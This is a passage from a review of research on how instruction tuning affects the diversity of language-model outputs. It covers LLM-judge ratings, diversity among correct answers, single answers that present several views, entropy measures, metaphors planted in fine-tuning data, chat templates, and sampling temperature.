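Small biases in the quality ratings also have a large effect because the formula multiplies the ratings together. If the judge overrates a tuned model's stories by 10 per cent and underrates a base model's by 10 per cent, two models with equal effective diversity will appear to differ by 49 per cent. GPT-4.1 mini is itself a tuned model, so it could plausibly give higher ratings to writing like its own. But people in West and Potts's poetry contests also tended to rank the base model's poems low when asked which they preferred,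 so the base model's low ratings may be deserved. Nobody knows whether the gap should be as large as the judge's ratings suggest.

Shypula and colleagues caution that a judge's scores are harder to interpret than the results of running a program, and that models may learn to exploit them. They also expect weaker judges to have trouble assessing stronger models. Their code results are therefore more reliable, but less relevant to creative writing.

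### Diversity among correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with answers that a program can check, so they didn't need weights. For each problem, they measured the embedding distance among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. If tuning lowers the first distance by 0.20 and the second by 0.12, for example, 60 per cent of the loss persists among correct answers, and the rest comes from the removal of wrong answers.

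| Task | Share of the loss that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions about format) | 83.4% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57% to 64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

Fewer errors therefore explain most of the diversity loss on the programming tasks but little of it on IFEval. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that each side of the debate is partly right, to a degree that depends on the task.

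This pattern fits what each benchmark checks. A mathematics problem has one right answer and often only a few natural ways to reach it, so removing errors removes a lot of variety. IFEval checks things like format and leaves most of the content open, so the base model's passing answers can still differ widely, much more than the tuned model's. Stories are more like IFEval than HumanEval, which suggests that removing bad stories would explain only part of the loss of diversity in creative writing. This is an inference from one model family, and it can't be tested the same way because stories have no correct version.

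The low figure for HumanEval may be misleading because it comes from an embedding model designed for ordinary sentences, which could miss differences in how programs work. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of the code. They report a distance of 0.53 for the Think model's correct HumanEval programs and 0.89 for correct MBPP programs by models that had skipped SFT and DPO. Because the benchmarks differ, these two numbers alone don't show how much structural variety tuning removed.

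The comparison may also understate how much tuning narrows the range of correct answers in general. The base model had a Vendi Score of 1.7 among roughly 8.5 correct answers out of 16. The tuned models scored 1.3 to 1.6 on most tasks, even though they had about 15 correct answers on school mathematics. A larger set has more room for distinct answers, so the tuned models scored lower despite an advantage. The base model's score also excludes problems it solved less than twice, so the remaining problems are easier on average.

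Karouzos and colleagues connect diversity among correct answers with *majority voting*, in which a user samples several solutions and takes the most common final answer. On school mathematics, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model was already right 93 per cent of the time, so it could have gained at most 7 points.

A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its written reasoning, which each solved about 49 per cent of a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model, and the RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as varied. That variety can't be the direct cause of the gain, because correct solutions all give the same final answer. Voting helps when the wrong answers differ from one another. A model with varied correct solutions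 may also make more varied mistakes, which would explain the connection.

### Several views in one answer

Tuning might make a model's answers to open questions more alike because each answer covers more. If five base-model answers each make a different point and a tuned model makes all five points every time, the tuned answers will be nearly identical, but a user who reads only one will learn more. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested this explanation on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. They distinguish *distributional pluralism*, in which repeated answers cover a range of views, from *Overton pluralism*, in which a single answer presents that range.

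They used 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 broader requests for information or advice, and drew five answers to each. They also tested the base model with a prompt containing three model answers to imitate, which changes its behaviour without any training. For the controversial questions, the results were:

| | Base | Base with example answers | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 2.21 | 4.00 | 4.78 |
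| Overlap in words between answers | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Length (base = 1) | 1 | 5.5 | 11.1 |

Showing the base model example answers was enough to produce about a third of the increase in overlap, and more than half of it on the broader requests. Some of the similarity therefore comes from answering like an assistant, which a base model can also do when given examples.

Lake and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the position each answer took on the controversial questions. The base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat version presented both sides in most of its answers. This is direct evidence of a shift towards answers that each cover several views.

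To look for lost information, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of the content in each of the base model's five answers also appeared in an answer from the chat version. GPT-4 separately rated how helpful each base answer was. When the chat version left out much of a base answer, that base answer was usually unhelpful. The researchers conclude that tuning mostly removes material that users would not miss.

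The ratings don't fully establish this. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of whole answers, so a blunt, one-sentence reply with an unusual and valuable point would still receive a low rating. A more basic problem affects the second measure of coverage, the overlap in words between the two answers, which can be low just because one answer is much longer. If a base answer uses 50 different words and a chat answer uses all of them plus 150 more, the overlap is only 0.25, even though the chat answer left nothing out. Short answers will therefore tend to score low on both coverage and helpfulness simply because they are short. Length also affects the overlap among a model's own answers, because long texts share more common words.

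The explanation applies to some open-ended tasks better than others. One answer can summarize several positions in a debate or list twenty product ideas, but it can't be five different short stories. A balanced summary may serve a single reader well, but a teacher who receives the same summary from thirty students will see less variety than if each had argued for one side.

### Randomness in wording and differences in meaning

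Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) also give length a central role in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*. They accept that tuned models usually choose tokens less randomly, but argue that the remaining randomness changes the meaning more. They compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Each model gave 100 answers to each of 100 prompts on four tasks: mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories.

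For each prompt, Cheng and colleagues calculated the *entropy rate*, R, which is the average uncertainty per token, and the semantic diversity of the answers, D, which is the mean distance between their embeddings. They then estimated how D changes with R, while controlling for length, task, prompt and model family. Without those controls written out, their equations are

base: ln( D / (1 − D) ) = 0.688R

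tuned: ln( D / (1 − D) ) = 2.011R − 0.325

R is measured in standard deviations from its mean. The slope is nearly three times as steep for the tuned models, which Cheng and colleagues interpret to mean that these models convert uncertainty into differences in meaning more efficiently.

The tuned models were not necessarily more diverse. At the same entropy rate, the equations predict higher diversity for the tuned model only when R is more than about 0.25 standard deviations above the mean. Tuning lowered the entropy rate in all twelve comparisons, which moves models towards the range where tuned models are less diverse. For example, the equations give a diversity of 0.59 for a base model with R = 0.5 and 0.21 for its tuned version with R = −0.5. Because the tuned model's slope is steeper, any fall in entropy also reduces its diversity more.

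The difference in slope could have an explanation other than better use of randomness. Base and tuned models could follow the same curve, on which a little randomness quickly produces different answers and further randomness adds less and less. Tuned models have low entropy, so they would be on the steep part of the curve, and base models would be on the flatter part. Cheng and colleagues report that their result holds under several other statistical models and measures of meaning, but they describe it only as an association.

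*Canopy entropy* is the total uncertainty over a whole answer. Its exponential is the effective number of complete texts that a model could produce. For stories, canopy entropy fell by 64 per cent after tuning in Llama, hardly changed in Qwen and rose by 29 per cent in Gemma, although uncertainty per token fell in all three. Tuned models can offset the lower uncertainty per token by writing longer stories, because each extra token is another chance for two stories to diverge. Base models often treated the prompt as a short passage to finish instead of a request for a story.

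More possible texts don't necessarily mean more plots, since a long story leaves more room to swap synonyms. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that entropy doesn't measure whether an answer is accurate or whether people would like it. Their analysis removes the effect of length but still counts a badly written story as much as a good one.

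## Prompts and sampling settings that narrow or widen the gap

Researchers usually prompt base and tuned models in different formats. If a different prompt can make a base model repeat itself, or make a tuned model vary its answers, part of the measured gap comes from how people prompt the models. Fortier and colleagues go further and argue that base models already tend towards similar answers, and that tuning only reveals and amplifies this.

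### Similarity after supervised fine-tuning

Fortier and colleagues first compared training stages on the 100 Infinity-Chat questions. The table gives the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same question.

| | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
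| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Their conclusion that convergence is already strong after SFT fits Olmo 3 better than Tülu 3. DPO reduced the distance between answers by about 14 per cent in the Olmo models but by a third in the Tülu models. After SFT, the smaller Tülu model's answers were no more alike than answers with different ideas often are, so the model may not have repeated its ideas much until DPO.

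DPO and RLVR made answers more similar overall, but the questions with the most uniform answers stayed nearly the same after SFT, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between consecutive stages. The comparison doesn't include a base model, so it can't show whether SFT created the similarity.

### Metaphors planted in the training data

To test what SFT can create, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors written by Claude. None of the 30 was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). They then sampled 100 metaphors on each topic from the fine-tuned model. For most topics, one image was clearly the most common, such as a river for time, although none of the 30 training metaphors used it.

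In further runs, the researchers added one metaphor for each topic, either an image the model already produced or an implausible one about food, such as time as a sandwich. When they added the model's most common image, it rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of the metaphors on its topic. The sixth most common image reached only 1 to 12 per cent, and the food images did not become common.

These runs trained only a small set of added weights. A repeat that trained all the model's weights gave similar results. The table shows how often the model used its usual image in that repeat.

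| | Nothing planted | Usual image planted | Food image planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (river) | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia (photograph) | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt (shadow) | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language (map) | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope (seed) | 30% | 60% | 26% |

Planting the food images lowered the average share of the usual image from 43 to 26 per cent, although the food images never appeared in the output. In the main runs, the share fell from 39 to 32 per cent. One odd example per topic seems to have made the metaphors more varied, which counts against Fortier and colleagues' suggestion that more diverse SFT data might not directly reduce repetition.

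SFT could also introduce an implausible image. The model learned to use the food metaphor for time when the training data contained it five to seven times, which is less than 1 per cent of the training set.

These results would make sense if each copy of a metaphor multiplied the odds of its image by five. One copy would then raise an image from 57 to 87 per cent, or from 1 to about 5 per cent. With one copy, an image that starts at 1 in 10,000 would rise to only about 1 in 2,000, which a sample of 100 would almost certainly miss. Seven copies would take it to 89 per cent. If this explanation is right, the food images failed because they started out so rare, not because SFT can only reveal existing habits. Developers' SFT datasets are far larger and can repeat a phrase or image many times. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test changes on that scale.

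### Base models prompted to sound like assistants

Fortier and colleagues then looked for the same repetition in base models. With a plain lead-in, the metaphors varied widely. Llama 3.1 compared nostalgia to "a form of schizophrenia" and to the smell of vanilla in a grandmother's kitchen. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added before the lead-in, it described time as a river in 87 per cent of its answers. The table shows the most common metaphor for each topic with this assistant-style opening.

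| | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The 87 per cent figure is the highest of the fifteen, and the median is 34 per cent. Time shows much more repetition than the other topics because it has two very familiar metaphors.

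The fine-tuned Llama model favoured the same images as the base model for time and doubt, but not for nostalgia, language or hope, which suggests that SFT did more than reveal the base model's preferences. The amount of repetition matched more closely, with the most common image averaging a 44 per cent share in the base model given the assistant-style opening and 43 per cent in the fully retrained model.

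Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model contains several sets of associations, and different prompts or SFT data bring out different ones. This is plausible, but it weakens the claim that SFT does not cause repetition. If SFT determines which of several images a model repeats, it partly causes the repetition users see.

The prompt with three example metaphors also produced many rivers and thieves, but the examples were themselves stock metaphors, such as love as a battlefield. A list of clichés is likely to continue with another cliché, so a good predictor of text should produce one. The researchers also tried other examples for the time metaphor:

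| Examples in the prompt | River | Thief | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three common metaphors | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| One common, one less common, one implausible | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Three less common metaphors | 27% | 2% | 71% |

With the less common examples, the base model used 26 other images. It therefore had many alternatives, and the prompt largely determined whether it used them.

The assistant-style opening raises a different problem, because a base model could have learned what an assistant's metaphors look like from chatbot replies in its pretraining data. The repetition would then come from pretraining but originate in the tuning of earlier models. Fortier and colleagues mention such exposure only as a possible reason why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge, and they did not analyse pretraining data. Chatbot text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since lists of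 ordinary metaphors had a similar effect.

Separate evidence suggests that base models lose some variety without any tuning. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, gave base models three to five tokens from a training document and compared the next few tokens with the real text, using a version of the Vendi Score that discounts variety in the openings. With sampling directly from the models' probabilities, OLMo scored 12 per cent below its training data, and Pythia and GPT-Neo each scored 8 per cent below theirs. Imitation of chatbots can't explain GPT-Neo's result, because the model dates from 2021, before chatbot text was common. However, these losses are small, and continuations of two to four tokens reveal little about ideas or plots.

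The model probably learns many of the stock images in pretraining, and SFT then makes it answer by default in a style where they are common. The evidence for this comes from one kind of writing, five topics and one fine-tuned model.

### The effect of the chat template

Changing the prompt also affects tuned models. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without their chat templates. For the story tasks, they drew ten answers to each of 512 prompts at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The table shows the mean embedding distance for premises from WritingPrompts and for ROCStory, a collection of short everyday stories.

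| | WritingPrompts, template | WritingPrompts, no template | ROCStory, template | ROCStory, no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion, SFT | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Across all nine tasks, the models' outputs were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. To see which part of the template mattered, Yun and colleagues tested three variations: replacing its special markers with meaningless ones, leaving only the plain words "user" and "assistant", and giving the instruction alone. They found that even the plain labels reduced diversity.

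Yun and colleagues conclude that structure in the prompt restricts what a model writes. But removing the template also departs from the model's training format, and this mismatch could cause the added variety. Another of their experiments helps separate the two explanations. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with a template and tested it with and without it, then trained and tested another version without any template.

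| | Trained and tested with template | Trained with, tested without | Trained and tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, WritingPrompts | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Distance, ROCStory | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Distance, Story Cloze | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| School mathematics correct | 39% | 24% | 44% |
| Format instructions followed | 31% | 16% | 31% |

The last two columns show nearly equal diversity on WritingPrompts, as they should if the template itself were the problem. On the other two story tasks, however, most of the gain disappears when training and testing match. The mismatched model also did worse at mathematics and following instructions, with scores close to the base model's 26 and 18 per cent. Without its template, a tuned model seems to behave partly like a base model, so some of the added variety may come from answers that don't do what the user asked.

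A study that prompts a tuned model with plain text, without its chat template, may find a smaller gap in diversity but underrate the tuned model's quality. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, gave plain text to base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. The tuned Qwen model scored below its base model on translation and summarisation, and they attribute this to the missing template.

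The template does not explain the whole gap. Peeperkorn and colleagues found a gap when both models received the same plain text, and most of the differences Li and colleagues found in their study of fiction remained when the base model also received an instruction.

### What a higher temperature adds

A higher temperature makes unlikely words more common, and most of those words are unsuitable. For example, at some point in a story, one word might have 80 per cent of the probability, ten good alternatives might share 19 per cent, and 10,000 unsuitable words might share the last 1 per cent.

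| Share of probability | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite word | 80% | 64% | 33% | 7% |
| Ten good alternatives | 19% | 28% | 28% | 11% |
| 10,000 unsuitable words | 1% | 8% | 39% | 81% |

As the temperature (T) rises, the good alternatives gain probability at first, then lose it to the much larger number of unsuitable words. Errors also accumulate over the length of a passage. If every word had these odds, 37 per cent of 100-word passages would contain no unsuitable word at T = 1, compared with about one in 3,000 at T = 1.2.

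In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) analyse this effect mathematically and test it on stories. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to imitate human stories, then measured how much of the range of human stories its outputs covered (recall), taking many prompts together as Peeperkorn and colleagues did. Raising the temperature at first improved recall little or not at all, then reduced it. The model had no preference tuning, so raising the temperature can fail to add useful variety even without preference tuning.

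*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the tuned model Qwen3.5 in which a few valid words had most of the probability and many other valid words ranked among invalid ones. Raising the temperature moved much of the probability to invalid words and left many valid ones unlikely.

The benefit of a higher temperature varies with the model and the prompt format. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) reports that higher temperatures brought three models closer to the random distributions they were asked to imitate, but the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model also strayed slightly further outside the correct range. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that a higher temperature helped the SFT checkpoint in their test on stories but barely affected the DPO and RLVR ones. Yun and colleagues found smaller gains with the chat template than without it.

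*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models over a range of temperatures, using comments on news articles. The tuned models had significantly lower semantic entropy, which measures how widely answers vary in meaning. A higher temperature can narrow the gap, but these studies give no reason to expect it to close the gap without reducing quality.

### Shared settings and recommended settings

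Researchers comparing two models also have to choose a temperature for each, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that no value is the natural choice. Using the same temperature for both is not neutral. Suppose that a base model chooses between two plots with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, and its tuned version with 95 and 5 per cent. The table gives the chance that two stories by the same model have different plots, assuming that temperature affects the choice of plot as it does the choice of a word.

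| | Base | Tuned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at T = 1 | 42% | 9.5% | 4 |
| Both at T = 0.6 | 32% | 1.5% | 22 |
| Base at T = 1, tuned at T = 0.6 | 42% | 1.5% | 29 |

Lowering the shared temperature reduces the gap slightly, from 33 to 30 percentage points, but makes it much larger as a ratio. A study that reports how much of the base model's diversity remains could therefore find a larger loss at a low temperature. Low temperatures also remove disordered text from the base model's output, which would make the measured loss smaller, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict without testing several settings.

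The last row of the table represents a comparison in which each model uses its own recommended settings. This would better reflect what users see, but it would combine the effects of training and settings. No study appears to have compared base and tuned models' stories under both identical and recommended settings.

A third option is to vary the temperature of both models and compare their diversity at equal quality. Sumita and colleagues varied temperature from 0 to 2 for translation and summarisation. Diversity generally rose with temperature, while quality was fairly stable up to 1.0 and then fell sharply. For stories, they measured diversity but not quality.

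Top-p also affects diversity. In Verine and colleagues' story test, a top-p of 0.9 reduced recall by about a third, from 0.086 to 0.058. Many studies of tuned models use 0.9 or 0.95. These limits probably remove more from a base model, which gives more probability to unlikely words, although some of what they remove is nonsense.

In Fortier and colleagues' fine-tuned model, sampling without a top-p limit lowered the average share of the most common image from 39 to 30 per cent, and raising the temperature to 1.2 lowered it to 28 per cent. The settings mostly changed how often the model repeated its most common image, which stayed the same in 14 of 15 cases.

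### Questions with a stock answer

Whether SFT appears to reduce or increase repetition also depends on the topic of the prompt. The Llama base model with the assistant-style opening used "river" in 87 per cent of its metaphors for time, compared with 57 per cent for the fully retrained model. For nostalgia, the most common image accounted for 30 per cent of the base model's metaphors and 79 per cent of the retrained model's.

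Diversity has less room to change when the prompt restricts the answer. One of Yun and colleagues' tasks asks for a sentence using given words, such as "hay", "eat" and "horse". Removing the chat template changed the diversity of these sentences by −7 to +30 per cent, depending on the model. For the ROCStory prompts, it raised diversity by 42 to 122 per cent.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that similar answers are desirable for some tasks and not for others, and notes that NoveltyBench and Infinity-Chat include only open-ended requests. Average scores on these two benchmarks therefore don't measure how much tuned models repeat themselves in ordinary use, which includes many questions with one right answer.

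A model that often compares time to a river may be conventional without being unusually narrow, because many people would make the same comparison. A request for a random city, however, has thousands of equally good answers and no obvious favourite. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered such a request with "Valparaíso, Chile", which is much harder to explain as a shared human convention.
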